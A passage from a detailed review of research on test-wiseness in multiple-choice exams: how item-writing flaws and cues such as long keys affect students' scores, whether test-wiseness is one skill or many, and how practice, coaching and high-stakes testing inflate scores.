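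| Exam | Students | Flawed questions | Average score, unflawed / flawed | Students passing on unflawed questions only | Students passing on flawed questions only | Students passing on the full exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 199 | 27 of 72 | 75% / 71% | 187 | 178 | 191 |
| B | 179 | 26 of 40 | 81% / 74% | 169 | 165 | 171 |
| C | 177 | 28 of 54 | 73% / 58% | 151 | 89 | 133 |
| D | 194 | 19 of 53 | 69% / 69% | 139 | 142 | 142 |

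The flawed questions were harder on three of the exams and equally hard on the fourth. Downing found this somewhat surprising, because medical students have taken many multiple-choice exams and are presumably very test-wise. But the flaws gave them little to exploit. Two-thirds of the flawed questions had a negative stem ("Which of the following will NOT occur...") or an unfocused one, such as "It is correct that:" followed by separate statements to judge. None of the recorded flaws was a long correct answer, a grammatical clue or a repeated word. Some questions included "All of the above", which can act as a cue, but these were a minority of the flaws.

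On exam C, a 15-point difference in average score became a 35-point difference in pass rate, from 85% to 50%. The average on the flawed questions was 58% and the pass mark was 59%, so a small change in marks could move many students above or below it. Measurement Research Associates found a similar pattern in a simulation based on real exam data and describe it as confirming Downing's result. In the simulation, 71% of candidates passed on the unflawed questions and 37% on the flawed ones, with an arbitrary pass mark of 65%.

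Downing's four exams produced 749 results. In 102 of them (14%), the student passed on the unflawed questions but failed on the flawed ones; the reverse happened in only 30. Downing concluded that perhaps 10–15% of the students tested had wrongly failed because of flawed questions. Later papers sometimes misstate this as 10–15% of the students who *failed*, a much smaller group.

Even the original claim is too strong, because nobody's grade depended on the flawed questions alone. Grading on the unflawed questions alone would have raised the number of passes only from 637 to 646, with 18 more in Exam C and a total of nine fewer in the other three. Some changes from pass to fail would have cancelled out changes from fail to pass within these totals, and dropping questions also makes an exam less reliable, so the table can't show how many students the flaws harmed.

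The flawed and unflawed questions also tested different facts, so the flaws may not explain all of the difference in difficulty. The same problem affects Downing's estimate of construct-irrelevant variance. He corrected the correlation between the two sets of scores for measurement error and treated any shortfall from a perfect correlation as the effect of flaws. This gave estimates from 0 to 41% of the variance, with a median of 20%. But two sets of flawless questions on different topics could also correlate imperfectly.

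### Nursing students near the pass mark

In *The impact of item-writing flaws in multiple-choice questions on student achievement*, Tarrant and Ware (2008) found that flaws had a different effect in ten nursing exams at a university in Hong Kong. Four reviewers classed 47.3% of the questions as flawed. The researchers compared students' results on the full exams with their results on the unflawed questions alone.

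Flawed questions seemed to help students near the pass mark. On the full exams, 779 students (94.3%) passed, compared with 748 (90.6%) on the unflawed questions alone. The flawed questions seemed to hurt strong students. On the full exams, 120 students (14.5%) scored at least 80%, compared with 173 (20.9%) on the unflawed questions alone. The flawed questions were not much easier or harder on average, but they were worse at separating strong students from weak ones. Tarrant and Ware suggest that borderline students benefited from the flaws, while high achievers relied more on knowledge and reasoning and less on test-wiseness.

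The formula is consistent with part of this explanation. A cue adds more marks for students who know less, so it could lift some of them over the pass mark. But a cue cannot explain why strong students would lose marks, unless they followed it against their better judgement. Confusing question stems could explain that loss. The reviewers looked for both kinds of flaw.

Test length may also explain some of the pattern. Removing nearly half the questions makes luck matter more, so more students score very high or very low. For example, a student with a 75% chance of getting each question right has about a 15% chance of scoring at least 80% on a 100-question test, but about a 26% chance on a 50-question test. A student with a 55% chance per question will score below 50% more often on the shorter test. The shorter nursing tests would have had more failures and more high scores even if the flaws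 had no effect. One could check this by removing the same number of questions at random and comparing the results.

### Are the questions with cues just easier?

Rogers and Bateson, whose results Yang quotes, examined six provincial school-leaving exams for questions that students might answer through test-wiseness. These made up between 43% and 80% of the four-option questions on each exam, and students' average scores were 9.2% to 18.4% higher on them than on the rest.

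Yang found smaller differences when 390 students in Shanghai took a practice version of TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The average score was 69.6% on the listening questions classed as susceptible and 62.5% on the others. In reading, the scores were 80.4% and 76.1%.

These differences don't reliably measure the payoff, because the susceptible questions may simply have been easier, as Yang acknowledges. Yang's procedure makes this harder to rule out, because the students' performance helped decide which questions counted as susceptible. Two judges first looked for questions they could answer without hearing the recording or reading the passage. Yang then checked their choices against the students' answers, including how often students had picked each distractor.

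The students also took a separate test of test-wiseness. If cues were producing the higher scores, results on this test should correlate more strongly with performance on the susceptible questions than on the others. In listening, the correlation was 0.30 for both sets. In reading, it was 0.38 for the susceptible questions and 0.34 for the rest, which was not a statistically significant difference. The test of test-wiseness was not very consistent, which could have hidden a real effect, but these figures give little support to cues as the explanation for the difference in scores.

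Interviews with 40 of the students show that a question can contain a cue that few test-wise students use. One listening question asked what archaeologists had found in some caves, and one of its distractors was the absurd "prehistoric desert people". Only two of the 23 students with high test-wiseness scores used absurdity to narrow the choice. The other 21 chose the correct answer because they had heard the speaker mention tools.

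### Testing one flaw at a time

A better way to measure how much a flaw helps students is to write each question twice, once with the flaw and once without. Pham, Besanko and colleagues (2018) did this in *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance*, writing ten pairs of five-option questions for each of ten flaws. They gave the questions as a mock exam to 263 medical students at the University of Adelaide. One group saw the flawed versions for the first five flaws and the unflawed versions for the other five, and the second group saw the reverse. Two pairs had transcription errors, which left 98 for analysis.

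| Flaw | Predicted effect on scores | Observed change, percentage points | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative stem | Lower | +10.4 | Yes |
| Clue from a term named after a person | Higher | +8.3 | Yes |
| Implausible distractors | Higher | +4.5 | Yes |
| Key is the longest option | Higher | +4.4 | Yes |
| Unnecessary wording | Lower | +3.9 | No |
| Options out of logical order | None | −1.5 | No |
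| "None" or "all of the above" as a distractor | Lower | −2.3 | No |
| Unclear direction in the stem | Lower | −2.8 | No |
| Two options that look like a pair | Higher | −3.6 | No |
| Main idea in the options instead of the stem | Lower | −13.1 | Yes |

Pham and colleagues count four of their ten predictions as confirmed, although their prediction that option order would have no effect also fits the data. They conclude that the effects of flaws are neither systematic nor predictable. This conclusion is too strong for cues, since three of the four flaws they expected to help students did so. It better describes the flaws they expected to hurt students, since only one clearly did.

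The effect of negative stems can depend a lot on the particular question. They raised scores by 10.4 points in Adelaide, perhaps because the one option that didn't belong was too obvious. But Pais, Silva and colleagues (2016) found in *Do item-writing flaws reduce examinations psychometric quality?* that flaws in stems and options made questions harder and less discriminating, and attributed this mainly to negative stems and "none of the above".

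The evidence for the long key and implausible distractors is fairly weak. Their p-values were 0.047 and 0.026, and neither would be significant after a standard correction for ten comparisons. With only ten pairs per flaw, the results may also reflect the particular questions chosen. Pham and colleagues found no significant differences when they compared the difficulty of the questions themselves. The students also knew what the study was about and saw the flawed questions one after another, which may have made them more alert to cues than usual.

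Even matched questions can differ in more than the flaw. Both versions of one question asked how to confirm that a breathing tube is in the right place. In the flawed version, the writers added the distractor "expired concentrations of oxygen" so that it would look like a pair with the correct answer, "expired concentrations of carbon dioxide". The unflawed version used "direct visualisation between the vocal cords" instead. The two distractors may not be equally tempting, so a change in scores could come from the medical content as well as from the cue.

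The long-key result still gives a rough idea of how much of the possible gain students get from a cue. The key was always the longest option in the flawed versions, so a student who chose the longest option whenever she was unsure could have avoided every wrong guess. Students missed 38% of the unflawed versions but gained only 4.4 points from the cue, about 11% of the possible gain. Some may not have noticed the length, and others may have been confident in a wrong answer and had no reason to look for a cue.

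Yang's students used cues much more readily on the separate test of test-wiseness. About 70% or more of them could use absurd, similar or opposite options to narrow the choice. But that test deliberately used unfamiliar material, and its instructions encouraged such strategies. Medical students answering questions about medicine had knowledge to fall back on, even when it was wrong. If the student in the first example achieved only 11% of the possible gain, she would gain about half a mark instead of 4.4.

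## One general skill or a collection of tricks

A student who has learned to pick the longest option may still not notice when only one option fits the question grammatically. If test-wiseness is one general skill, a student who is good with one cue should be good with others, perhaps including cues she has never met, whereas if it is a collection of tricks, she has to learn each one separately. A third possibility is that tests of test-wiseness mostly measure how able or well informed she is.

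### Questions that only a cue can answer

To tell these views apart, researchers need questions on which knowledge of the subject doesn't help. They usually write questions about invented or very obscure facts and plant one cue in each. For example, a question might ask why the Treaty of Almsbury collapsed and offer three short reasons and one long, carefully qualified one. There was no such treaty, so a student who beats chance on many questions like this must be using the length of the options. With several questions for each cue, researchers can score a student on each cue as well as overall.

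Gibb's 1964 test has 70 items that look like difficult history questions and contain seven kinds of cue. Nguyen reports that college students with no training in the cues averaged 29.67 in Gibb's own group of 92 and 24.08 in a group of 173 that Harmon, Morse and Morse tested in 1996. If each question had four options, blind guessing would earn 17.5 on average and perfect use of the cues would earn 70. On that assumption, the first group made about 23% of the possible gain over guessing and the second about 13%. These averages can't show whether most students used a few of the cues or a few students used most of them.

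Slakter, Koehler and Hampton published test-wiseness scales for schoolchildren in 1970. Slakter and Koehler's later work with Crehan covered four cues: words shared by the stem and an option, absurd options, options that mean the same thing, and absolute terms.

Harvill (1985), in *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of Health Science Students*, used a test of test-wiseness with medical content. Each of its two forms has 24 questions, four for each of six cues: similar options, an umbrella term that covers the other options, a giveaway in another question, convergence, a long correct answer, and a word shared by the question and the correct answer. Thirty-nine entering medical students averaged 64.1% on one form and 65.7% on the other. Harvill was unsure whether to keep the convergence questions.

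### Evidence for one skill

Thorndike had described test-wiseness as a lasting, general influence on scores. Crehan, Slakter and Koehler (1974), in *Longitudinal Studies of Test-Wiseness*, checked whether it lasts by testing 539 students in grades 5 to 11 twice, two years apart. Average scores rose significantly in four of five comparisons. The researchers also concluded that test-wiseness was stable, meaning that students who did well the first time tended to do well again. Both findings can hold if most students improve by similar amounts.

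These results fit a general skill that grows during schooling, but separate tricks could produce them too. A student who knows the length rule at 11 will probably still know it at 13. If she can still spot absurd options as well, her total stays high even if the two tricks are unrelated. Older students also read better and know more about the world, which makes absurd options easier to recognise.

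Supporters of a general skill can also point to the reliability of total scores. A reliable test ranks students in much the same order when they retake it or take an equivalent version. KR-20 estimates reliability from a single sitting by measuring how consistently students perform across the questions, with values near 1 showing high consistency. Harvill found a KR-20 of 0.65 for each of two test forms and 0.79 for the two combined, and students' scores on the two forms correlated at 0.68. Nguyen reports values from 0.66 to 0.84 for Ferrell's 46-item test, which combines cue use with deduction.

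### Why a reliable total can hide separate skills

KR-20 depends on the number of questions as well as on how closely they are related. If *k* questions are equally difficult and the average correlation between two of them is *r*, then

KR-20 = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With 24 questions, a KR-20 of 0.65 requires an average correlation between questions of only about 0.07. Several patterns of correlation could produce that average. In each of Harvill's forms, only 36 of the 276 pairs of questions share a cue. The table gives three invented patterns that all produce a KR-20 of 0.65.

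| Pattern | Correlation between questions with the same cue | Correlation between questions with different cues | Expected correlation between the two forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skill | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| Six overlapping skills | 0.25 | 0.045 | 0.72 |
| Six unrelated skills | 0.55 | 0 | 0.83 |

In the last row, a student who is good with long keys is no more likely than anyone else to be good with absolute terms. Yet the total score is as consistent by this measure as it would be with a single skill.

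The patterns do differ in how well the two forms should agree, because the second form tests the same six cues again. Harvill's figure of 0.68 lies between the first two rows, which is weak evidence against six wholly unrelated skills. With only 39 students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.82, and any mismatch between the forms would have lowered the measured one. The figure is also consistent with either a single skill or six overlapping ones.

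### Evidence for separate skills

In 1972, Diamond and Evans found that a sixth-grader's score on one cue was a poor guide to her score on another, as one would expect if children pick up tricks one at a time. This comparison is more relevant than the reliability of a total score because it directly tests whether the skills go together.

But short tests make the correlation between skills look weaker than it is. The expected correlation between two scores is the correlation between the underlying skills multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If a single skill lies behind two cues and the subtest for each cue has a reliability of 0.3, the scores will correlate at only 0.3. Under the one-skill pattern in the table, a four-question subtest would have a reliability of just 0.24. Low correlations between cues are therefore good evidence for separate skills only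 if each subtest is long enough to rank children consistently.

Pike took a middle position, dividing test-wiseness into a general component and components specific to particular question formats. Keeping track of time helps on almost any exam, while comparing two quantities without calculating them helps only on questions that ask which is larger. On this view, a student who handles one format well should have some advantage on the next but would still have to learn the tricks of each format.

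Test-wiseness may be partly specific to a test's format. Nguyen cites a 1996 study by Bridgeman and Morgan of high-school students taking Advanced Placement exams, which contain both essays and multiple-choice questions. Students who usually did better on multiple-choice tests and students who usually did better on essays showed the same patterns on these exams, although the two groups had equal general ability. Nguyen takes this as a sign that test-wiseness is a specific kind of ability. However, the students who did better on essays may have just been better writers.

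### Eleven kinds of strategy

Nguyen tested the structure of test-wiseness with a questionnaire. College students rated statements such as "I choose the answer that is longer than other options", first for what they knew about taking tests and later for what they had done on a particular test. This method covers many more strategies than a cue test. But students may know about a cue without spotting it in a question, or use one without realising it.

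Nguyen then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables that could explain the correlations among many answers. She compared three models of the students' knowledge:

- eleven kinds of strategy that are related to one another
- eleven kinds that are unrelated
- two broad kinds, based on the 1965 outline's division between strategies that depend on the test maker and those that don't

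The comparative fit index measures how well a model reproduces the correlations, and values above 0.90 usually count as good. The index was 0.82 for the model with eleven related kinds, 0.65 for the model with unrelated kinds and 0.52 for the model with two broad kinds. None of the models fitted well on this index, although the first met the usual standard on another.

Nguyen did not test a model with a single general skill. It would probably have fitted about as badly as the model with two broad kinds, because it is the special case in which the two kinds are identical. She also did not test a model with one general skill and several specific ones, which would be closest to Pike's view.

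The strategies that involve cues or deduction fell into three of the eleven groups. One covered physical features, such as the length and position of an option. Another covered wording, including grammar, absolute terms and words shared with the stem. The third was deduction, such as rejecting two options that imply each other. After Nguyen corrected for unreliability, the correlations between these three groups ranged from 0.39 to 0.46. This is closer to the overlapping skills in the table than to either extreme. Some of the overlap could come from the questionnaire, because people who tend to agree with statements would rate all three groups highly.

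### How much of it is ability?

Green and Stewart argued in 1984 that test-wiseness is best seen as an "artifact" of general ability combined with experience. If ability alone explained it, scores on different cues would still correlate, but the correlation would largely disappear among students of equal ability.

Millikin (1975), in *Some correlates of test-wiseness among high school students*, found that the test-wiseness of 306 eleventh-graders was significantly related to their grades, general mental ability and standardised achievement test scores. Converting the reported statistics gives correlations of roughly 0.24, 0.30 and 0.36. If the test-wiseness scores had a reliability of 0.65, correcting for this would raise the correlation with mental ability to about 0.38, but ability would still account for only about a seventh of the variation in test-wiseness.

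Correlations like these are hard to interpret because ability and achievement tests often use multiple-choice questions, and test-wiseness may raise scores on those questions. The influence could therefore run in both directions. In a 1974 study that Nguyen describes, Rowley partly addressed this problem by testing vocabulary and mathematics with both free-response and multiple-choice questions. Among students with equal free-response scores, those with more test-wiseness did better on the multiple-choice vocabulary questions. The correlation was 0.27, so test-wiseness accounted for about 7% of the remaining differences in scores. In mathematics the correlation was close to zero.

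The vocabulary result suggests that test-wiseness is more than knowledge of the subject. But a student may recognise a word she could not define unaided, so some of the 7% could reflect partial knowledge. The difference between the subjects may come from the questions, since options that are all numbers give few clues through grammar or wording.

Harmon found in 1997 that differences in intelligence did not fully explain scores on Gibb's test. In her study of 220 undergraduates, students' reports of their own strategies explained 6% of the differences in scores after she controlled for intelligence. A second questionnaire, about which strategies work best, explained 13%. That figure is less informative than it looks because the questionnaire included questions that students had to solve with test-wise strategies, so Harmon was to some extent using one test of test-wiseness to predict another.

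### Cue use that needs some knowledge

Rogers and Bateson found that cues work best for students with partial knowledge, and they proposed an explanation of how test-wiseness and knowledge combine. A student first tries to answer from what she knows. If she can't, and she has little test-wiseness, she guesses or leaves the question blank. A test-wise student with partial knowledge goes back and forth between the stem and the options, looking for a feature she can exploit with one of her strategies, and guesses only if she finds none. Rogers and Bateson called the process that directs this search a "cognitive monitor".

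In one study, 936 high-school students took a test that included 24 questions on four strategies, and researchers interviewed some of those with very high or very low scores. Only two strategies clearly separated the groups. The test-wise students more often eliminated options they knew to be wrong, which by definition requires partial knowledge, and they more often treated two options that implied each other as a pair to accept or reject together. School principals also rated the test-wise students as more academically talented. The use of elimination and the principals' ratings both support the view that knowledge and ability explain part of the difference, but comparing only extreme scorers makes differences look larger than they are among typical students. Nguyen also points out that the evidence for the monitor came from a small number of interviews.

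If Rogers and Bateson are right, questions about invented facts leave out the partial knowledge that helps make a cue useful in a real exam. A student can score well on these questions by applying rules mechanically, yet gain little in chemistry if she knows too little to choose between the last two options. Another student may do badly on them because she normally relies on half-remembered facts to decide which cues to trust.

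Nguyen's results also suggest that ability cannot explain all cue use in the same way. The students in her study took a test of cognitive ability and then reported which strategies they used. The table shows how their reported use of each of the three kinds of strategy correlated with other measures. "Self-monitoring" is how much they said they checked their thinking and progress during the test.

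| Strategies reported | Score on the ability test | Earlier SAT or ACT score | Self-monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical cues | −0.30 | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| Wording cues | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Deduction | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.26 |

Students who relied on length and position tended to score lower. This sets the first row apart from the other two, which would not be expected if all cue use were a by-product of ability. Nguyen suggests that these strategies harm performance on a well-built test, which could happen when a student follows length instead of a sound hunch. But weaker students face more questions they can't answer, so they may turn to these cues more often. The negative correlation with earlier SAT or ACT scores makes this explanation plausible, since what the students did on the later test could not have changed those scores.

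The last column fits the idea that some cue use is close to automatic. Choosing the longest option takes little thought, while working out that two options rule each other out requires attention to the question's structure. But both measures are self-reports, and students who like to describe themselves as careful may also claim to use more strategies that sound clever.

### Correlations depend on exposure

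In all of these studies, the students' past exams could have affected the correlations. Suppose teachers at one school write careless exams with many different cues, while teachers at another write careful ones. Students at the first school may learn several unrelated tricks, and students at the second may learn none. In a sample from both schools, scores on the different cues will correlate even though no general skill exists. Millikin found significant differences in average test-wiseness among Mexican-American, Black and White students. Unequal exposure to tests could explain them, but so could differences in language or schooling.

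Too little exposure can also hide a general skill that would develop later. Students need several exams to detect a weak cue, and young children have taken few. One sixth-grader may have learned from a particular teacher's exams that the longest option is often correct, while a classmate learned from another's that options with words like "always" are often wrong. Among such children, scores on the two cues will show little connection. After many more exams with both flaws, each child might learn both rules separately, or one might realise that the two have a common cause. Diamond and Evans's result comes from children near the start of this process, so it can't show whether they would later develop a general skill.

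Heavy exposure to exams does not have to raise the correlations between students' scores on different cues. If nearly every student learns nearly every cue, their scores will differ very little, and the correlations may fall when test-wiseness is highest. The rise in scores that Crehan and colleagues found is consistent with students learning more cues as they take more exams, but two more years of school also improve reading and reasoning.

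The kind of exposure may matter as much as the amount. In Nguyen's study, self-teaching from test-preparation materials had a correlation of 0.22 with students' reported use of physical cues, but only 0.07 with their reported use of wording cues. For taking a course that covered test-taking, the correlations were 0.03 for physical cues and 0.11 for wording cues. If students learn different cues from different sources, how strongly the use of one cue correlates with the use of another will depend partly on what those sources contain.

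To find out what heavier exposure does, researchers would have to vary the exposure. They could give one group many exams with the same flaws and a second group exams without them, then test both on a cue neither had seen.

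## What carries over from one test to another

Few researchers have varied how many flawed exams students take. Many have instead taught test-taking directly, or given people a test twice, and measured performance on a later test. If the transfer of test-wiseness depends on shared flaws, students should gain only when the later test repeats the cues they have learned, even if the two tests look similar in other ways.

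### New questions with the same cues

In 1970, Slakter, Koehler and Hampton taught students several cues using programmed texts. These booklets explain one small step at a time and have readers check their answer before moving on. Students who worked through the booklets did better on new questions containing those cues.

In *Test-wiseness*, Thoma and Köller (2018) found that training in test-wiseness also works in German. They based a 24-question test on an existing English one and gave it to 252 students. Some had been trained in test-wiseness, and both the trained and untrained groups included students who knew the topic and students who didn't. Both knowledge and training raised scores. Most earlier research came from English-speaking countries, so this result makes it less likely that the skill is specific to English or to American schooling. It does not show how often ordinary German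 exams contain the cues that test-wise students use.

The measured effect of training depends on how much the test-takers already know. Under the payoff formula, the same training would look three times as effective among students who know a quarter of the answers as among students who know three-quarters.

A higher total also doesn't show that students improved on cues nobody had taught them. If half of the questions carry taught cues and half carry others, a gain of three marks could come entirely from the first half, so researchers would need to score the two halves separately. Even a gain on the untaught half could arise simply because the lesson told students that the options may contain clues. Researchers could measure how much of the gain comes from that hint alone by adding a third group, told only that the test contains careless mistakes.

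Diamond and Evans's results with sixth-graders give some reason to expect little spillover from one cue to another, but those children had picked up what they knew by themselves. Teaching students *why* test writers lengthen the correct answer might help them more with untaught cues than only telling them to choose the longest.

### The convergence rule on real tests

In 1982, Jeffrey Smith of Rutgers University taught students a single strategy for multiple-choice questions, finding the option that shares the most with the others. They did better on these questions than students who had not learned it. The strategy depends on how writers build the wrong options, not on the subject, so it could in principle help on tests in many fields.

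Some intelligence tests may contain the same kind of clue. *Convergence principles* proposes three rules, stated in set theory, for working out the correct answer from the options alone. It applies these rules to two intelligence tests and reports an experiment, and the results support the idea that the options contain usable information.

The rule is less reliable on the five questions from Ohio's high-school graduation test that Smith printed without their stems in *Multiple-Choice Answers* (1998). One set of options is 7,000 kg, 0.0007 kg, 0.007 kg and 2 kg. Three contain a 7 and two of those are small decimals, so the rule narrows the choice to 0.0007 kg and 0.007 kg. The correct answer is 0.007 kg. Another set is 2⅝, 3⅜, 3⅞ and 2⅞ inches. The last two share the most parts with the other options, but the correct answer is 2⅝ inches.

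The missing stem, which asks for the difference between 6¼ and 3⅝ inches of rain, explains the failure. A student who subtracts 3 from 6 and ¼ from ⅝ gets 3⅜, one of the distractors. That distractor comes from a likely arithmetic mistake, not from swapping parts of the correct answer. A student trained in convergence could therefore lose marks on questions whose distractors come from common mistakes.

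Smith uses the five questions to illustrate the claim that many tests of knowledge are really tests of general intelligence. They are far too few to measure how often the rule works, but they show that the same strategy can succeed on one question and fail on another from the same test, even though both share a subject, a format and a publisher.

### Memory of the questions and skill with the format

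People usually score higher the second time they take a test, even without instruction. They might remember the questions, or they might have become better at taking that kind of test. Researchers separate these explanations by comparing people who retake the same form with people who take an alternate form, which has different questions but the same format, content and intended difficulty.

In 1984, James Kulik, Chen-Lin Kulik and Robert Bangert combined the results of 40 studies of practice on aptitude and achievement tests. Taking one practice test raised later scores by about 0.42 of a standard deviation when students retook the same form, and by about 0.23 when they took an alternate form. If scores follow a bell curve, the first gain would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 66th, and the second would move the student to about the 59th.

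The reasoning behind the comparison is simple subtraction. Let *M* be the gain from remembering particular questions, *F* the gain from skill with the format and *R* everything else, such as feeling calmer or having learned more of the subject. Then

gain on the same form = *M* + *F* + *R*

gain on an alternate form = *F* + *R*

so the difference is *M*. With Kulik and colleagues' figures, *M* is 0.19, or a little under half of the gain on the same form.

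This estimate is rough because the two figures come largely from different studies, whose participants and tests may have differed in other ways. The components also overlap, because a student who remembers the answer to a question doesn't need format skill to answer it. Suppose a student misses 40 questions the first time, and that memory alone or format skill alone would recover a tenth of them, or four marks. If the two work independently, she gains 7.6 marks on the same form, not eight. Subtracting the four marks for format skill then leaves 3.6 for memory instead of four.

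Later reviews found the same pattern. In 2007, Hausknecht and colleagues combined 50 studies of ability tests, with more than 134,000 participants, and found that scores rose by an average of 0.26 of a standard deviation when people took a test again. Gains were nearly twice as large on identical forms as on alternate ones, and larger when people were coached between sittings. In 2018, Scharfen, Peters and Holling examined 122 studies, including many in which people took a test more than twice. Scores rose by about a third of a standard deviation between the first and second sittings and levelled off after the third. Gains were again larger on identical forms.

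People can learn a test's questions from others who have taken it. *Test Coaching on Assessments of Cognitive Constructs* (Do, 2010) examined this with employment tests, which companies often reuse for long periods. Casual sharing of questions raised scores by a small to moderate amount compared with a control group. Organised sharing can cover much more of a test. The paper describes websites where candidates for computing certificates post questions from memory and vote on the best answers, and cites research that found these posts "surprisingly accurate". Most of one question bank was available after about eight months.

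Questions shared by earlier test takers can earn a student many marks if the test reuses them, but none if it has replaced them. Reusing questions is an extreme case of an idiosyncratic flaw, because what the student learns from the shared questions has no use anywhere else.

### Why the gain on alternate forms is not all test-wiseness

The gain of 0.23 on alternate forms is an upper limit on what people learn about a format from a single practice test, and much of it probably doesn't come from using cues. Someone who has taken a timed test knows how fast to work, wastes less time on the instructions, and may be less anxious. Good pacing is test-wiseness in the broad 1965 sense, but it doesn't give her marks she hasn't earned.

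Practice can also teach the skill that a test is meant to measure. For example, some intelligence tests show a grid of shapes with one missing. A person who works out that the shapes rotate from left to right in one grid will look for rotation in the next. Psychologists disagree about whether this counts as better reasoning or as familiarity with one kind of puzzle, and the answer depends on what the test maker wanted to measure.

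Part of the gain can also come from who retakes a test. People who had an unlucky first attempt are more likely to try again, and their scores would tend to rise even if they had learned nothing. Studies that retest everyone avoid this problem, but studies of job applicants who chose to retest often can't.

Practice without feedback is also a poor way to learn cues. A student who notices that some options are longer than others can't tell whether length predicts the right answer until she knows which answers were right, and publishers of ability tests seldom release them. She could rely on the questions she was sure about, but those are only part of the test. She can therefore get used to the format quickly while learning very little about the test writers' habits.

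The pattern of gains supports the same conclusion. Kulik and colleagues found that people of high ability gained more from practice than people of low ability. Cues add the most marks for people who know the least, so if practice mainly taught cues, we would expect people of low ability to gain more. Able students could have learned the cues so much faster that they gained more despite needing them less, but a simpler explanation is that they benefited more from practising the task itself.

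### Courses for standardised tests

The next kind of transfer is from a lesson in test-taking to a published exam, where the instructor usually doesn't know which questions will appear. Several groups of researchers have combined studies of such courses, and their results differ more than one might expect. All effects below are in standard deviations.

| Review | Kind of course | Average effect |
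|---|---|---|
| Bangert-Drowns, Kulik and Kulik, 1983 | Coaching for achievement tests | 0.25 |
| Samson, 1985 | Test-taking skills, for achievement tests | 0.33 |
| Scruggs, White and Bennion, 1986 | Test-taking skills, elementary-school pupils | about 0.10 |
| Kulik, Bangert-Drowns and Kulik, 1984 | Coaching for the SAT | 0.15 |
| Kulik, Bangert-Drowns and Kulik, 1984 | Coaching for other aptitude tests | 0.43 |

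Each average mixes different kinds of teaching. One course might spend an hour on filling in answer sheets, while another spends weeks on practice questions. Samson found that longer programmes had larger effects, as did Scruggs and colleagues. This is hard to explain if courses work by passing on a few cue rules, because an instructor can teach "choose the longest option" in a minute. Longer courses may help more because students need time to practise, or because these courses teach more of the subject.

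In a 1953 SAT study that Pike reviewed in 1978, Henry Dyer compared coached seniors at one private boys' school with uncoached seniors at another. Coaching added about 5 points to verbal scores and 13 to mathematics scores, on a scale from 200 to 800. The mathematics gain was larger among boys who were not taking a mathematics course at the time. This suggests that the coaching partly made up for missing lessons, since a trick for spotting the right option should have helped the boys taking mathematics just as much.

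Some early studies reported much larger gains, but they tended to examine long, intensive courses and to lack a comparison group. Students who retake the SAT after six months of schooling usually do better even without coaching. People who pay for a course may also be more ambitious than those who don't, so comparing the two groups can exaggerate the benefit. Powers and Rock adjusted for such differences in a 1999 study of commercial coaching and estimated its effect at about 8 points on the verbal section and 18 on mathematics.

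Time spent in class explains much of the difference between studies. In 1981, Samuel Messick and Ann Jungeblut found that gains grew with hours of instruction, but each extra hour added less. They estimated that raising either section's average by more than 20 to 30 points would take nearly as much time as full-time schooling, and a course that long mostly teaches reading and mathematics.

In 1973, Franklin Evans and Lewis Pike tested how much of the gain depends on format. They gave eleventh-graders 21 hours of instruction aimed at one of three kinds of mathematics question. The ordinary kind required students to solve a problem. The other two required them to decide which of two quantities was larger, or whether the given facts were enough to solve a problem. Instruction raised scores on the kind of question it addressed, and scores rose more on the two unusual formats than on the ordinary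 one.

This fits Pike's later division of test-wiseness into a general part and parts specific to each format. Most students had years of practice with ordinary mathematics questions, so there was less left to teach them. The unusual formats gave them something new to learn, which helped on any test that used those formats but on few others. Coaching was therefore a problem for test makers even if no single question was flawed, and they eventually dropped some of the formats that were easiest to coach.

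Cues probably account for little of the gain on professional tests, because editors remove most of them. Suppose a cue appears on 5% of the questions and is right half the time, and a student knows 60% of the answers. On a 100-question test with four options, following the cue instead of guessing adds 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.005 marks per question, or half a mark in total. If the standard deviation is 15 marks, the gain is 0.03 of a standard deviation, a fifth of the average effect of SAT coaching. On the more carelessly written exam in the first example of the payoff formula, the gain was 4.4 marks, or 0.29 of a standard deviation. A student would therefore gain more from a lesson on the cues in her teacher's quizzes than from one on the cues in the SAT.

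### Gains that stayed with one test

Schools face stronger pressure than individual students to raise scores on a particular test. In much of the United States, officials have used test results to reward or punish schools. The education researcher Daniel Koretz and his colleagues asked whether the resulting gains also appear on a second test of the same subject. If children have learned more mathematics, they should do better on any reasonable mathematics test.

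In 1991, Koretz, Linn, Dunbar and Shepard reported on a large school district that had replaced one commercial achievement test with another in the late 1980s. Third-graders' average mathematics score fell by about half a school year on the new test, then recovered over the next four years. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of third-graders who had not prepared for it. These students scored about half a school year lower than on the new test, close to the district's average when it first switched.

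To check whether the children had tried less hard on a test that didn't count, the researchers gave other classes a parallel form of the district's current test, also without consequences. Third-graders' mathematics scores on it were close to the official results, which makes low effort an unlikely explanation. The parallel form had different questions, so the gain didn't depend on memorised answers. The gain carried over to another form of the same test but not to a different publisher's test of the same subject.

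In a larger example, Kentucky introduced a new testing programme in the early 1990s, with cash rewards for schools that improved. Koretz and Sheila Barron compared the state results with those from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that has no consequences for schools. In two years, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test but did not rise on NAEP. Mathematics scores rose on both tests, but roughly four times as much on the state test. Kentucky had designed its test partly to reflect NAEP's standards for what students should know, so different official goals can't easily explain the gap.

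Brian Jacob found something similar in Chicago, where the school system began holding back pupils with low scores and putting failing schools on probation in 1996. Scores on the test that counted rose sharply, but scores on a low-stakes state test showed no comparable gain. Jacob analyzed individual questions and attributed the improvement to skills specific to the test and to greater effort by students.

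Koretz uses "score inflation" to mean gains that exaggerate what students have learned, and the term covers more than test-wiseness. Teachers may shift lessons towards topics that a test often covers and away from those it leaves out, which is called reallocation. Students do learn the favoured topics, but their scores are no longer a good guide to how well they know the neglected ones. Teachers may also coach students in how the test presents a topic, for example by having them practise only the style of graph it uses. Jennings and Bearak showed in 2014 why reallocation raises scores. State tests covered some parts of the curriculum year after year and left others out, and students did better on questions about the parts that past tests had often covered.

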